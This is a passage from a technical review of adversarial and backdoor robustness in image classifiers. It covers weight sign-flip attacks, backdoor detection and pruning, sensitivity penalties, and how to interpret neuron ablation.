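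There are two methods for choosing the weights. The simpler method takes the largest weights in the first ten layers, with at most one per filter. The other also runs the network once on random noise and uses the gradient to estimate how strongly each weight affects the output. The table shows the share of accuracy lost.

| Network | 2 changes, by size | 2 changes, by size and gradient | 10 changes, by size | 10 changes, by size and gradient |
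|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6.6% | 99.8% | 51.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 32.4% | 32.4% |
| VGG-16 | 53.8% | 53.8% | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.5% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 99.6% |

The famous ResNet-50 result therefore depends on the gradient. The paper gives two different figures for the accuracy lost after eight changes made without the gradient, 99.7% in one table and 40.8% in another. The general finding extends beyond ResNet-50, since ten changes reduced accuracy by over 60% in more than 40 of the 48 networks, and larger networks weren't consistently less vulnerable.

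Random changes usually did much less. Reversing 100,000 randomly chosen weights had little effect in many of the networks, but at least 16 of the 48 lost half their accuracy or more. ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, so 100,000 is only 0.4% of them, and a random selection of that size would probably miss any particular critical weight. In smaller networks, the same number of changes affects a larger share of the weights, about 3% in MobileNet-V2, which may explain some of the losses.

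### Why one reversed weight misleads every later layer

Filters in the first layer often detect edges. A standard edge detector, the Sobel filter, has the weights −1, −2, −1 in its top row, zeros in the middle row and 1, 2, 1 in the bottom row. On a patch of even brightness, the top and bottom rows cancel. The table gives the filter's output when dark pixels are 0 and light pixels are 1.

| Patch | Original filter | Top middle weight reversed | Bottom middle weight reversed too |
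|---|---|---|---|
| All light | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Dark above, light below | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Light above, dark below | −4 | 0 | 0 |

With one weight reversed, the filter responds to a plain white wall as strongly as to a real edge. VGG-16 applies each first-layer filter at 50,176 positions per image, and the wrong weight is used at every one. Every second-layer filter takes input from the resulting map, but its weights were learned for a map that is zero wherever the image is plain, so its output is wrong too. The errors continue through the later layers to the logits. A weight in the final layer, by contrast, multiplies one activation and changes only one class's logit.

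The second reversal removes the false response to plain areas. In this example the filter also stops detecting straight horizontal edges, so the network has in effect lost one neuron, which most networks tolerate well. Reversing the two left-hand corner weights instead would leave a working edge detector at half strength. Galil and colleagues give the general formula for the change in a filter's output when weights i and j are both reversed:

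$$\Delta y = -2\,(w_i x_i + w_j x_j)$$

Here x_i and x_j are the pixel values under the two weights. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so if the weights have opposite signs, as they do on the two sides of an edge detector, the terms partly cancel. In MobileNetV3-Large, two changes reduced accuracy by 81.3%. A third change lessened the drop to 47.0% when it was in the same filter as an earlier one, but increased it to 94.0% when it was in a different filter.

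The effect of reversing weights in ShuffleNetV2 depended heavily on their layer. The network's largest weights are in late layers, and reversing the five largest reduced accuracy by only 0.4%. Reversing just one in the first two layers reduced it by 93.9%. Many early filters in Inception-v3 also ranked highly by Ghorbani and Zou's Shapley values.

An older study supports the idea that a neuron that wrongly responds strongly does more harm than a silent one. Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, flipped single bits in the stored weights of 19 image classifiers. Most of the networks had at least one weight where flipping a single bit removed over 90% of the network's accuracy. The worst flips did this by making a weight enormous, not by changing its sign. For example, flipping one bit turns 0.15625 into about 5 × 10^37.

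In a small digit classifier with ReLU, about 50% of the weights could cause a loss of more than 10% in this way. When Hong and colleagues replaced ReLU with a function that lets negative values through, the figure rose to 99%. This makes sense because an enormous negative weight usually makes a neuron's input negative, and ReLU then sets the output to zero. This effectively removes the neuron, but the network usually works without it. An enormous positive weight outweighs everything else. We can therefore learn little from these results about which weights matter in normal operation, since almost any weight does damage if it becomes large enough.

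### Large weights and important weights

Galil and colleagues' success with large weights seems to conflict with the overlap of at most 25% that Chen and colleagues found between the largest and the most important weights. A standard approximation helps to reconcile them. Near the end of training, the gradient is close to zero, so the change in loss when a weight w changes by Δw is roughly

$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac{1}{2} H\,(\Delta w)^2$$

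H is the curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises as that weight moves away from its trained value. Removing a weight changes it by −w and adds about ½Hw² to the loss. Reversing its sign changes it by −2w and adds about 2Hw², four times as much. The formula is only reliable for small changes, and reversing a large weight is a large change, but it shows why size alone is a poor guide, since a large weight with low curvature hardly affects the loss. Galil and colleagues assume that curvature is fairly even within a layer. Size would then rank weights well within one layer but badly across a whole network. The ShuffleNetV2 results fit this.

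The two studies also had different tasks. Galil and colleagues needed to find only one or two harmful weights among millions, and it didn't matter how many harmless ones were equally large. Chen and colleagues compared sets containing a tenth of the network. An overlap of 25% is still two and a half times what chance would produce, so size is a useful first clue, especially when looking only at early layers.

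The true overlap may also be higher than 25%. Chen and colleagues ranked weights by removing each one and measuring accuracy, and they acknowledge that in large networks the resulting changes are close to noise. They used 6,000 test images for CIFAR-10, so accuracy can only change in steps of 1/6,000. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so large numbers of them must tie, and ordering ties arbitrarily pushes the measured overlap towards chance.

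Changing a tenth of the weights at once gives a clearer signal. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, adding a fixed amount to the largest 10% of weights lowered accuracy by 45 percentage points, compared with 6 points for a random 10%. Dividing the largest 10% by a fixed factor lowered accuracy by 79 points, compared with 3 for a random 10%. This second comparison is less fair because division changes large weights more.

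Chen and colleagues then set a tenth of the weights to zero, kept them there and retrained the rest for 20 passes through the training images. The networks recovered unless the tenth removed was the one with the largest weights. In that case, the paper gives the final accuracy as 10–20% below normal in one place and close to random guessing in another. When the researchers divided that tenth into narrower bands, only removing a band around the top 0.1% kept the ResNets from recovering.

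In ResNet-50, 0.1% is still about 25,000 weights, thousands of times as many as Galil and colleagues reversed. Retraining also identifies weights the network can't replace, while a sign change without retraining identifies weights the network currently depends on, including some it could easily replace.

Galil and colleagues also tested whether vulnerability is concentrated in a few weights by protecting selected weights from an older attack, which used real images to choose up to ten bits to flip. Without protection, ResNet-50 lost an average of 93.9% of its accuracy. Protecting the 250 highest-ranked weights reduced the loss to 39.1%, and protecting 1% of all the weights reduced it to 1.3%. MobileNet-V2 still lost 44.3% with 1% of its weights protected. So in some networks, but not all, nearly all the weights that this attack needs are in a small, identifiable group.

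The results of these experiments include the loss in accuracy but not which wrong labels the damaged networks gave. On ImageNet, a network that labelled every image "ostrich" and a network that guessed at random would both score 0.1%. Lost accuracy therefore doesn't show that a network can be forced to give a chosen label. The evidence for that comes mainly from backdoors.

### Raising one neuron at a time

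A backdoor is a rule trained into a classifier that gives images containing a chosen pattern, called a trigger, a chosen label. Other images get their usual labels, so testing the classifier on ordinary images won't reveal the backdoor. In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) looked for backdoors inside the network. They reasoned that training would make one or a few neurons respond to the trigger, and that a high activation in such a neuron would make the chosen label win. Their method, artificial brain stimulation, is named after applying electric current to parts of a brain and observing the response.

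The method needs only one ordinary image per class. It runs each image through the network, raises or lowers one neuron's activation in steps while holding the rest of its layer fixed, and records every logit. For each label, it takes the smallest rise in the logit across all the images, so a label scores highly only if the neuron raises it whatever the image shows. The neuron's score is the gap between its highest-scoring label and the second highest. Liu and colleagues use the gap because an ordinary neuron often represents something that several classes share. One clean neuron in a CIFAR-10 network strongly raised two labels, while a backdoor neuron raised only one.

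This test is stricter than neuron sensitivity, Δ, because a backdoor neuron must give every image the same label, not just change the label of one. In the penultimate layer, though, almost any neuron would pass if its activation were raised far enough. Raising an activation adds most to the score of the class to which the neuron has its largest weight, so eventually that class has the highest score for every image. A forced label is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor unless an image can produce the activation.

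The second stage tests this by searching for a trigger. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes a search for a small pattern that raises the suspect neuron's activation while changing the other neurons in its layer as little as possible. In Liu and colleagues' illustration, a neuron has an activation of 20 on an ordinary image, and an activation of 70 makes the network label the image a car. If the search finds a pattern that raises the activation to 70, and the same pattern makes the network label other images as cars, the method reports a backdoor. A neuron that detects a real feature of cars usually isn't flagged at this stage, because it can't reach the required activation without many other neurons changing too.

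Liu and colleagues tested 177 networks with backdoors and 144 without, covering seven architectures and six datasets. They detected over 90% of the backdoors in most settings, and in many settings they detected all of them. The main alternative, Neural Cleanse, searches for the smallest pattern that forces each label, without examining individual neurons. On CIFAR-10, with triggers covering 6% of the image, it detected about 67% of backdoors with all 50,000 training images but only 20% with one image per class.

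### When the backdoor isn't in one neuron

Liu and colleagues state their main assumption: raising a single neuron's activation is enough to raise the output for the chosen label. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, found that this assumption often fails. They ran Liu and colleagues' released code on VGG-16 and ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs. The code missed backdoors that worked over 99% of the time when 11% of the training images had contained the trigger, and it gave these networks scores close to those of clean ones.

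Qiu and colleagues suggest that when fewer training images contain the trigger, the backdoor is spread over many neurons, so no single one forces the label, but they didn't measure this directly. Their result also conflicts with the original tests, which included networks where as few as 1% of training images had the trigger. The original paper gave only one score for networks trained with different shares of triggered images, which Qiu and colleagues suspect was the best one. They found Neural Cleanse the most reliable of the three detection methods they examined, though it too failed on most of the deeper networks.

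The scan also assumes that the trigger works on images of every class. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (2021) distinguishes these universal backdoors from label-specific ones, which change the label only for images of one class. A neuron behind a label-specific backdoor might force the chosen label on images of dogs but have no effect on images of trucks. The scan would then miss the neuron, because it takes the smallest rise across all images.

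### Pruning neurons that are easy to disturb

Other defenders try to remove a backdoor without first finding its trigger. *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) found that backdoors affect the peaks of neurons' activation maps more than their overall size. One would expect this from a small patch, which changes a few positions strongly and leaves the rest alone. Pruning neurons according to these peaks made the backdoors less effective.

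Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, multiplied all the neurons' weights and biases at once by factors slightly above or below 1, choosing the factors that caused the most errors on clean images. When the factors were limited to the same range, networks with backdoors made more errors than a clean network. Most of the backdoored networks' wrong answers were the backdoor's label, even though no image contained the trigger. Wu and Wang's explanation is that backdoor neurons are almost inactive on clean images, and changing the weights and biases activates them.

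Wu and Wang chose which neurons to prune by giving each one a multiplier between 0 and 1 and adjusting the multipliers so that the network stayed accurate both normally and when disturbed. They then removed the neurons whose multipliers fell below 0.2. A ResNet-18 has only 4,810 neurons by their count, so 500 clean images were enough. The table gives averages over six kinds of backdoor in CIFAR-10 networks.

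| Treatment | Accuracy on ordinary images | How often the trigger works |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 97.6% |
| Pruning neurons that are easy to disturb | 92.5% | 1.2% |
| Pruning inactive neurons in the last convolutional layer, then retraining | 92.0% | 21.3% |
| Retraining only, with large steps | 87.0% | 3.0% |

Wu and Wang's method clearly did best, but its results depend on its settings. With stronger disturbances calculated in ten steps instead of one, one of the six triggers still worked 31% of the time after pruning. This happened because so many neurons had become easy to disturb that the backdoor neurons no longer stood out. Clean networks also have some easily disturbed neurons, so finding one doesn't prove that a network has a backdoor.

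All six kinds of backdoor date from 2020 or earlier, and Wu and Wang used their standard settings, so the low success rates don't show how well pruning would work against a backdoor designed to resist it. The detection rates from 2019 have the same limitation, and neither set of figures shows how well these early defences would work against the backdoors of 2025 and 2026.

The number of neurons that must be pruned to disable a backdoor roughly indicates how concentrated it is. In ResNet-18, Wu and Wang had to remove about 5% of the neurons, or roughly 240, before the trigger mostly stopped working, though some of those may have had nothing to do with the backdoor. In a four-layer network for handwritten digits, removing just two neurons from the second convolutional layer cut the trigger's success rate to 0.4% and left accuracy at 99.0%. Removing 150 neurons from the same network's fully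 connected layer left the trigger working 4.4% of the time and reduced accuracy to 92.5%. A forced label can therefore depend on a couple of neurons in one layer and on a much larger group in another.

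## Making classifiers depend less on single neurons

Pruning disables many backdoors because a classifier doesn't need the planted neurons to recognise ordinary images. A normally trained classifier depends more on its sensitive neurons for that task.

### Removing neurons

Suri and Evans tested whether pruning sensitive neurons could make a network more robust, but found no amount of pruning that did so without destroying its accuracy. Removing the 20% of penultimate-layer neurons with the lowest average Δ lowered accuracy by 9 points and robustness by 3. The pattern was the same in ordinary and adversarially trained networks. Removing nearly half of the neurons, starting with the least sensitive, had almost no effect on accuracy or robustness.

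The losses make sense because a neuron with a low Δ usually has very different weights to two classes. The classifier relies heavily on such a neuron to tell those classes apart, which is also why an attacker can exploit it. Suri and Evans suggest that the least sensitive half can be removed because other neurons carry the same information. That may be true of some, but about a fifth of the neurons in their VGG-19 barely vary from image to image, and removing those would change little even if no other neurons carried the same information.

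Removing neurons has worked better for fixing a narrower problem. Ghorbani and Zou trained SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network with 2,976 neurons, to label photographs of celebrities as male or female. It labeled 98.0% of new celebrity photographs correctly. On PPB, a set of faces that represents Black women, Black men, white women and white men equally, it labeled only 54.7% of the Black women correctly. Ghorbani and Zou then calculated each neuron's Shapley value for accuracy on PPB and switched off the neurons with the most negative values.

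Accuracy on Black women rose to 81.9%, and average accuracy on PPB rose from 84.9% to 91.7%. Accuracy on the celebrity photographs fell slightly. Choosing the neurons by conductance instead raised the PPB average to only 88.7% and required removing more neurons.

The repair probably made the network worse at recognising men. If the four groups are equally large, a gain of 27.2 points for Black women raises the average by 6.8 points, which is the entire reported gain. Accuracy on white women also improved substantially, so accuracy on men must have fallen. That would happen if removing the neurons mainly made the answer "female" more likely for every face. Adding a constant to the logit for "female" would have been a useful comparison. The paper describes using separate images to choose and test neurons on ImageNet but doesn't describe doing so on PPB, so selection may have inflated the gain.

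### Penalising sensitivity during training

After pruning failed, Suri and Evans tried to train a network without very sensitive neurons. Putting Δ itself into the training loss didn't work well, because the network could satisfy it by inflating the logits or making the weights tiny. They used two related quantities instead:

$$\frac{\lambda_1}{k(|Y|-1)}\sum_{j}^{\max_k}\sum_{r\neq y}\big|W[j,y]-W[j,r]\big| \;+\; \frac{\lambda_2}{k}\sum_{j}^{\max_k}\left|\frac{z_j\,(W[j,y]-W[j,\hat r])}{\sum_i z_i}\right|$$

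Here y is the correct class, r runs over the other |Y| − 1 classes, and r̂ is one of them, presumably the runner-up. Each sum over neurons j includes only the k neurons with the largest values. The coefficients λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two terms.

The first term penalises large differences between a neuron's weight to the correct class and its weights to rival classes. These differences are the denominators in the formula for Δ, so shrinking them makes it harder to cause a misclassification by pushing that neuron. The second term penalises a neuron whose contribution to the margin is large relative to the layer's total activation.

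In the toy airplane network, with k = 1, "wing" determines both terms. Its weights to the two classes differ by 1.5, more than those of "wheel" (1.2) or "sky" (0.5). "Wing" contributes 3.0 to the margin and the activations add up to 4.5, so the second term is 3.0/4.5 ≈ 0.67 before multiplying by λ₂.

This penalty can also be reduced without making the classifier depend less on single neurons. Doubling every penultimate activation and halving every weight that follows halves both terms but leaves all the logits unchanged. Training evidently did more than this, since nearly all the neurons in the finished network had high values of Δ after scaling by their ordinary variation, and the doubling and halving wouldn't affect those scaled values.

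The table shows how often attacks changed the labels that the CIFAR-10 networks assigned. The neuron attack is the one described in the section on adversarial images, with 16 separate attempts per image.

| VGG-19 network | Accuracy | PGD, L2 | Neuron attack, L2 | PGD, L-infinity | Neuron attack, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.0% | 97.8% | 97.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Trained against L2 attacks | 86.7% | 34.8% | 31.8% | 71.2% | 66.7% |
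| Trained against L-infinity attacks | 78.3% | 34.4% | 33.1% | 50.7% | 47.9% |
| Trained with the penalty | 92.9% | 40.8% | 45.5% | 49.5% | 66.9% |

The penalty works very well when tested with PGD. It halves the success rate of L-infinity attacks while barely reducing accuracy and adding little training time. Suri and Evans conclude that the network resists these attacks better than one trained specifically against them. Both terms seem to matter, because with either one alone PGD still succeeded on about 60% of images under the L2 limit.

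The results of their own neuron attack contradict that conclusion. PGD and the neuron attack search the same set of permitted images, so the more successful attack gives the better estimate of how vulnerable a network is. The penalised network keeps its label on at most 33.1% of images under the L-infinity limit, compared with 49.3% for the network trained against such attacks. PGD was the stronger attack on both adversarially trained networks, so it missed adversarial examples mainly on the penalised one.

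A likely reason is gradient masking, where the gradient gives an attack little useful guidance even though adversarial examples exist nearby. PGD ran with 100 steps and 20 restarts, so too short a search doesn't explain its failure. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) lists signs of masking. One is that attacks made without access to the network do better than attacks that use its gradients, when they should do worse. Suri and Evans report that images made to fool an ordinary network often fooled the penalised one too. They give no figures, so their result can't be compared with PGD's, and they suspect that the images transfer because the two networks have similar boundaries between classes.

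AutoAttack would be a better test of robustness. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings: two versions of PGD with different losses, a search for the nearest class boundary, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients. There seems to be no published test of Suri and Evans's penalty with AutoAttack or anything similar, so 33.1% is an upper limit on its robustness, and the true figure could be far lower.

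In *Adversarial Robustness via Stochastic Regularization of Neural Activation Sensitivity*, Fidel, Bitton and colleagues (2020) instead penalised how strongly each neuron responds to small changes in the pixels. They also pushed the class boundaries away from the training images. They say the penalty makes adversarial examples harder to find by flattening the loss. A flat loss could mean that there are fewer adversarial examples, or only that gradient-based attacks no longer find them.

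### Replacing the weighted sums

Another proposal changes the step that turns penultimate activations into a label. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, argues that the weighted sums normally used react too strongly to small changes in the activations. The alternative represents each class by a typical set of activations, such as the average over its training images, and chooses the class whose set is nearest to the image's own. In a normally trained ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, this method stayed accurate under tiny pixel changes that made the accuracy of the weighted-sum version collapse. However, it also reacts less to real differences between classes, which limits its accuracy.

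The distance formula can't be the whole explanation. The squared distances from an image's activations z to two class averages a and b differ by

$$\lVert z-a\rVert^2-\lVert z-b\rVert^2 = \lVert a\rVert^2-\lVert b\rVert^2-2\,z\cdot(a-b)$$

This is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, so an ordinary last layer with suitable weights would give the same labels. Any real gain in robustness must come from the activations and weights that training produces. Part of the apparent gain could come from gradients that are less useful to the attack. Wang recognizes this problem in a more complex version of the method, where small pixel changes can cause sudden jumps inside the network, and tests that version with adversarial images made on several substitute networks.

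### Dropout and batch normalisation

Two common training techniques also affect how much a network relies on single neurons, although neither was designed for this purpose. One is dropout, which switches off a random fraction of neurons at each training step. Morcos and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits with dropout fractions of 10%, 20% and 30%, using either correct or shuffled labels. They then removed neurons in random order. All the networks kept nearly all their training accuracy until the fraction removed reached the dropout fraction used in training. Beyond that point, the networks that had memorised shuffled labels lost accuracy quickly.

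Their explanation is that storing the same information in several neurons helps a network withstand dropout, but making more copies than training requires has no benefit. The networks trained on correct labels tolerated the removal of neurons about equally well whatever the dropout fraction, so the experiment gives little reason to think that more dropout makes a normal classifier depend less on single neurons.

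Ghorbani and Zou found a clearer benefit, though they compared only two networks. They trained a second SqueezeNet on celebrity faces with a random half of its neurons switched off at each step. Its accuracy was 95.0% instead of 98.0%, but its Shapley values were closer to zero, and removing its most valuable neurons did less damage. It also worked without almost half of its least valuable ones. Yet removing the top 30 neurons, about 1% of the network, still destroyed its performance. Losing a random half of its neurons, as it did in training, is a much easier test than losing the 30 most valuable.

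Batch normalisation rescales each neuron's values during training so that their mean and variance stay steady between batches of images. Morcos and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with and without it, and the networks with it kept substantially more accuracy as the researchers removed neurons at random. The neurons in those networks were less selective but carried more information about the class overall, because each helped to distinguish several classes. These experiments measured robustness only to missing neurons, not to adversarial images.

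### Training for more or less selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos controlled selectivity directly. They trained networks with the loss

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha\,\overline{SI}$$

where the last factor is the average class selectivity of the neurons in each convolutional layer, averaged again over the layers. A negative α discourages selectivity and a positive α encourages it. Because the researchers chose α, differences between the networks are effects of the training and can't be accidents of which neurons happened to become selective.

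Much of the selectivity was unnecessary for accuracy. In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, lowering average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. At 0.12, accuracy was about the same as at 0.35. In a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, average selectivity could fall by a factor of about 20 while accuracy dropped by only 2 points. Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy far more, to about 25% in the ResNet-18 at the strongest setting.

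A network might reduce the penalty by shifting selectivity from single neurons to combinations of neurons, where the formula wouldn't detect it. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the most selective weighted combinations of activations. These also became less selective, so the penalty wasn't just shifting selectivity. Meta AI (2020) summarised the work by saying that networks naturally learn as much selectivity as they can without losing accuracy. That understates the result for the ResNet-18, whose selectivity had already lowered its accuracy by 2 points.

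In a second paper, *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) tested the same kind of networks on images damaged by blur, noise, changes of brightness and other natural corruptions, at five levels of severity. Discouraging selectivity raised the ResNet-18's average accuracy on these images from 13.5% to 17%, with gains on all 15 types of corruption. The advantage generally remained after they allowed for differences in accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, the less selective networks did better on 14 of 19 types.

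The effect reversed for adversarial images. Under both the one-step attack and PGD, less selective networks lost more accuracy than more selective ones, once the pixel changes were large enough to outweigh the differences in clean accuracy. In the less selective networks, small pixel changes altered the output more, and attacks changed the activations of the early layers in more independent directions. Leavitt and Morcos's explanation is that when most neurons respond to most images, an attack can easily change more of them than it can in a selective network.

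They also checked for gradient masking by attacking networks trained without any selectivity penalty and showing the resulting images to the others. The highly selective networks resisted strong versions of these images better too, so masking doesn't fully explain their advantage, though it could explain some of it. Images made on one network may also fail on another just because the two networks differ. In addition, PGD changed each pixel value by only 0.0001 per step, so it would need more than 600 steps to reach its stated limit of 16/255 from the original image. The comparison may therefore cover only much smaller changes.

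Training for robustness also changes how selective neurons are. Adversarial training with PGD left more neurons permanently inactive and made the remaining ones more selective. Stronger attacks during training increased this selectivity further. Training on mixtures of distorted images, which helps against natural corruption, made neurons less selective.

### The best robust classifiers of 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. The table lists the most robust network in three of the leaderboard's categories, with the best accuracy of any ordinary network for comparison.

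| Images and limit | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Best ordinary network, clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

The newest networks on the leaderboard date from 2024, so better ones may exist that nobody has submitted. Researchers still use the leaderboard to find robust classifiers. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), for example, took 17 ImageNet networks from its top 24.

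On CIFAR-10, the leading network is about as accurate on clean images as Suri and Evans's penalised VGG-19, but it withstands more than twice as many L-infinity attacks, even though it was tested against a stronger set. It is also a much larger network, so the difference isn't due to the training method alone. However, Bunzel found that adversarially trained networks were on average 7.6 points less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet.

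All three leaders use a small change to their neurons called MeanSparse. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, take a finished, adversarially trained network and block small movements of each neuron around its average. If a is a value in the neuron's map before the activation function, and μ and σ are the neuron's mean and standard deviation over the training images, the new value is

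$$a' = \begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a-\mu|\le \alpha\sigma\\ a & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With a mean of 1.0, a standard deviation of 0.5 and α = 0.2, MeanSparse changes a value of 1.08 to 1.0 but leaves 1.3 as it is. The idea is that values near the mean carry little information about the label but let an attacker make many small changes. MeanSparse raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.56% to 62.12% on ImageNet, with almost no loss on clean images. The gradient is zero in the blocked range, which could hinder gradient-based attacks without making the network more robust. AutoAttack partly guards against mistaking this effect for robustness because it includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. Adversarial training still provides nearly all of the robustness, and MeanSparse adds 2 or 3 points without spreading influence over more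 neurons.

### Whether spreading influence causes robustness

Spreading influence across neurons can protect a label against a change to one neuron without protecting it against a change to the image. Suppose the margin between two classes is 4. In one network, a single neuron separates the classes with a weight difference of 8, and in another, eight neurons separate them with a difference of 1 each. Shifting one neuron changes the label at 0.5 in the first network and at 4 in the second. But an attack that can shift all eight neurons together only has to shift each by 0.5. If the L2 size of the whole shift is limited, the second network is still better protected, because the attack needs a shift of 1.41 instead of 0.5. The benefit of spreading therefore depends on how easily pixel changes can move many neurons at once.

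Adversarially trained networks are the most reliably robust, but they don't seem to spread influence across more neurons. Adversarial training left the distribution of Δ in VGG-19 largely unchanged, and it produces more selective neurons, more inactive neurons and more activations of zero. Suri and Evans's penalty instead made nearly all activations nonzero. If robustness came mainly from involving many neurons, adversarially trained networks should look more like the penalised one.

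Leavitt and Morcos come closest to a causal test, and their results favour spreading for natural corruption but count against it for attacks. However, selectivity describes what a neuron responds to, and a neuron that responds to every class can still have a large effect on one margin. The sensitivity penalty acts directly on a neuron's influence, and the strongest attack tried on the penalised network succeeded on 66.9% of images instead of 99.9%. Some of that difference may be real, but masking could account for all of it.

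Experiments have shown that less selective neurons can make a classifier more robust to natural corruption, but not that spreading influence over more neurons makes it more robust to attack. Suri and Evans released their code, so running AutoAttack on a network trained with their penalty would be an easy next test.

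## How far ablation and attribution results count as explanations

Researchers usually judge a neuron's importance by replacing its activation and checking whether the predicted label changes, or by calculating an attribution score that estimates the effect. A large effect is not enough to conclude that the neuron caused the error, because the replacement can put the network into a state that no image produces. Other neurons can also hide or share the effect. If the network stores information in combinations of neurons, a single neuron may be the wrong thing to examine.

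### What to put in a neuron's place

Morcos and colleagues warned that fixing a removed neuron at a value it almost never takes would probably ruin the network's performance, whatever the neuron normally does. When they removed more and more neurons from convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, fixing the neurons at their average did significantly more damage than fixing them at zero, so they used zero in all their other experiments.

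For many ReLU neurons, the average activation is an unusual value, even though it sounds like the more neutral choice for ablation. For example, a neuron that outputs 10 on one image in ten and zero on the rest has an average of 1, which it never outputs.

| Replacement value | Images on which the activation changes | Average change | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10% | 1.0 | 10 |
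| The average | 100% | 1.8 | 9 |
| The value from another random image | 18% | 1.8 | 18 |

Setting the neuron to zero leaves nine images in ten unchanged, while setting it to its average alters every image. The average gives the smallest squared change of any constant, but small changes on every image can add up when a researcher replaces many neurons at once. That could explain the CIFAR-10 result, though Morcos and colleagues didn't test this. In the CLIP vision transformer, by contrast, setting the two enormous activations to zero was harmful and setting them to their averages was almost harmless, presumably because they are large on nearly every image.

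When Ghorbani and Zou calculated Shapley values, they replaced each removed neuron's output with its average. Their finding that losing a random 10% of neurons ruins Inception-v3's accuracy may therefore depend partly on the replacement value, and repeating the test with zero would show how much. Their comparison between the top 20 neurons and 20 random ones is safer, because they replaced both groups in the same way.

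Resampling replaces the neuron's activation with its activation on another image, chosen at random, instead of a constant, and repeats this with many images. The neuron then takes only values it really outputs, although their combination with the other activations may still be new. The choice of replacement can greatly affect how often the label changes. Suppose the neuron in the table is at zero on some image, and its weight to a rival class is 2 higher than its weight to the current label. Raising it to its average of 1 lowers the margin by 2. Resampling leaves it at zero nine times out of ten and otherwise lowers the margin by 20, so the average reduction is also 2. Using the average therefore changes the label if the margin is 1.5 but not if it is 5, whereas resampling changes it in 10% of draws in both cases.

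Resampling also adds wrong information as well as removing the right information. In Singh and Krishna's radar reconstruction model, giving the 64 chosen neurons their noise-free activations from the same scene recovered 44.4% of the quality lost to speckle. Activations from a different scene, matched for the size of their effect on the layer's output, made the loss about 20% worse. If resampling a neuron causes an error, the network may have lost something it needed or received something misleading.

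A researcher can also search for the least harmful constant. For neuron i, this is

$$a_i^* = \underset{a}{\arg\min}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} L(x_n;\, z_i = a)$$

where L is the network's loss on image x_n when the neuron's activation z_i is fixed at a. No other constant does less damage on those images, so an odd choice of constant can't be to blame for what remains. The remaining damage comes from the neuron's inability to vary with the image. The drawbacks are that the search takes more computation, and a group of neurons needs a joint search. The method also makes sense only over many images. On a single image, the search would just find whichever activation most favours the correct label.

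### Needed, sufficient, or only able to cause an error

"This neuron caused the error" can mean at least three things. The change in the neuron's activation may have been necessary for the error, so that reversing it would restore the correct label. The change may have been sufficient, so that making it alone on the original image would produce the error. Or the neuron may only be able to cause an error if someone changes its activation enough.

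The toy airplane network shows how these can differ. On the original photograph, "wing" is at 2.0, "wheel" is at 1.5 and the margin for "airplane" is 1.7. The network labels two altered photographs, A and B, as "truck". In A, "wing" falls to 1.2 and "wheel" rises to 2.3. In B, "wing" falls to 0.8 and "wheel" rises to 3.0.

| Margin for "airplane" | Photograph A | Photograph B |
|---|---|---|
| Altered photograph | −0.46 | −1.90 |
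| Altered, with "wing" returned to 2.0 | +0.74 | −0.10 |
| Altered, with "wheel" returned to 1.5 | +0.50 | −0.10 |
| Original, with only the change to "wing" | +0.50 | −0.10 |
| Original, with only the change to "wheel" | +0.74 | −0.10 |

The error on photograph A requires both neurons, while either neuron alone is enough to cause the error on photograph B. Neuron sensitivity can't distinguish these cases because Δ depends only on the original photograph.

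There is a simple rule behind the table. Let m be the original margin and c_i the amount by which neuron i's movement lowers it. The margin then ends up below zero by

$$e = \sum_i c_i - m$$

In a two-class classifier, suppose an attack changes the correct class's logit lead from m to −e, and penultimate-layer neuron i contributes c_i to that drop. The neuron is sufficient for the error if c_i is greater than m, and necessary if c_i is greater than e. Whether a neuron is necessary therefore depends partly on the attack. An attack that stops just past the decision boundary leaves e close to zero, so almost every neuron that moved in the harmful direction seems necessary. PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, which makes e larger, so returning any one neuron to normal may not correct the label. A researcher who reports whether restoring a neuron corrected a label should also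 report e.

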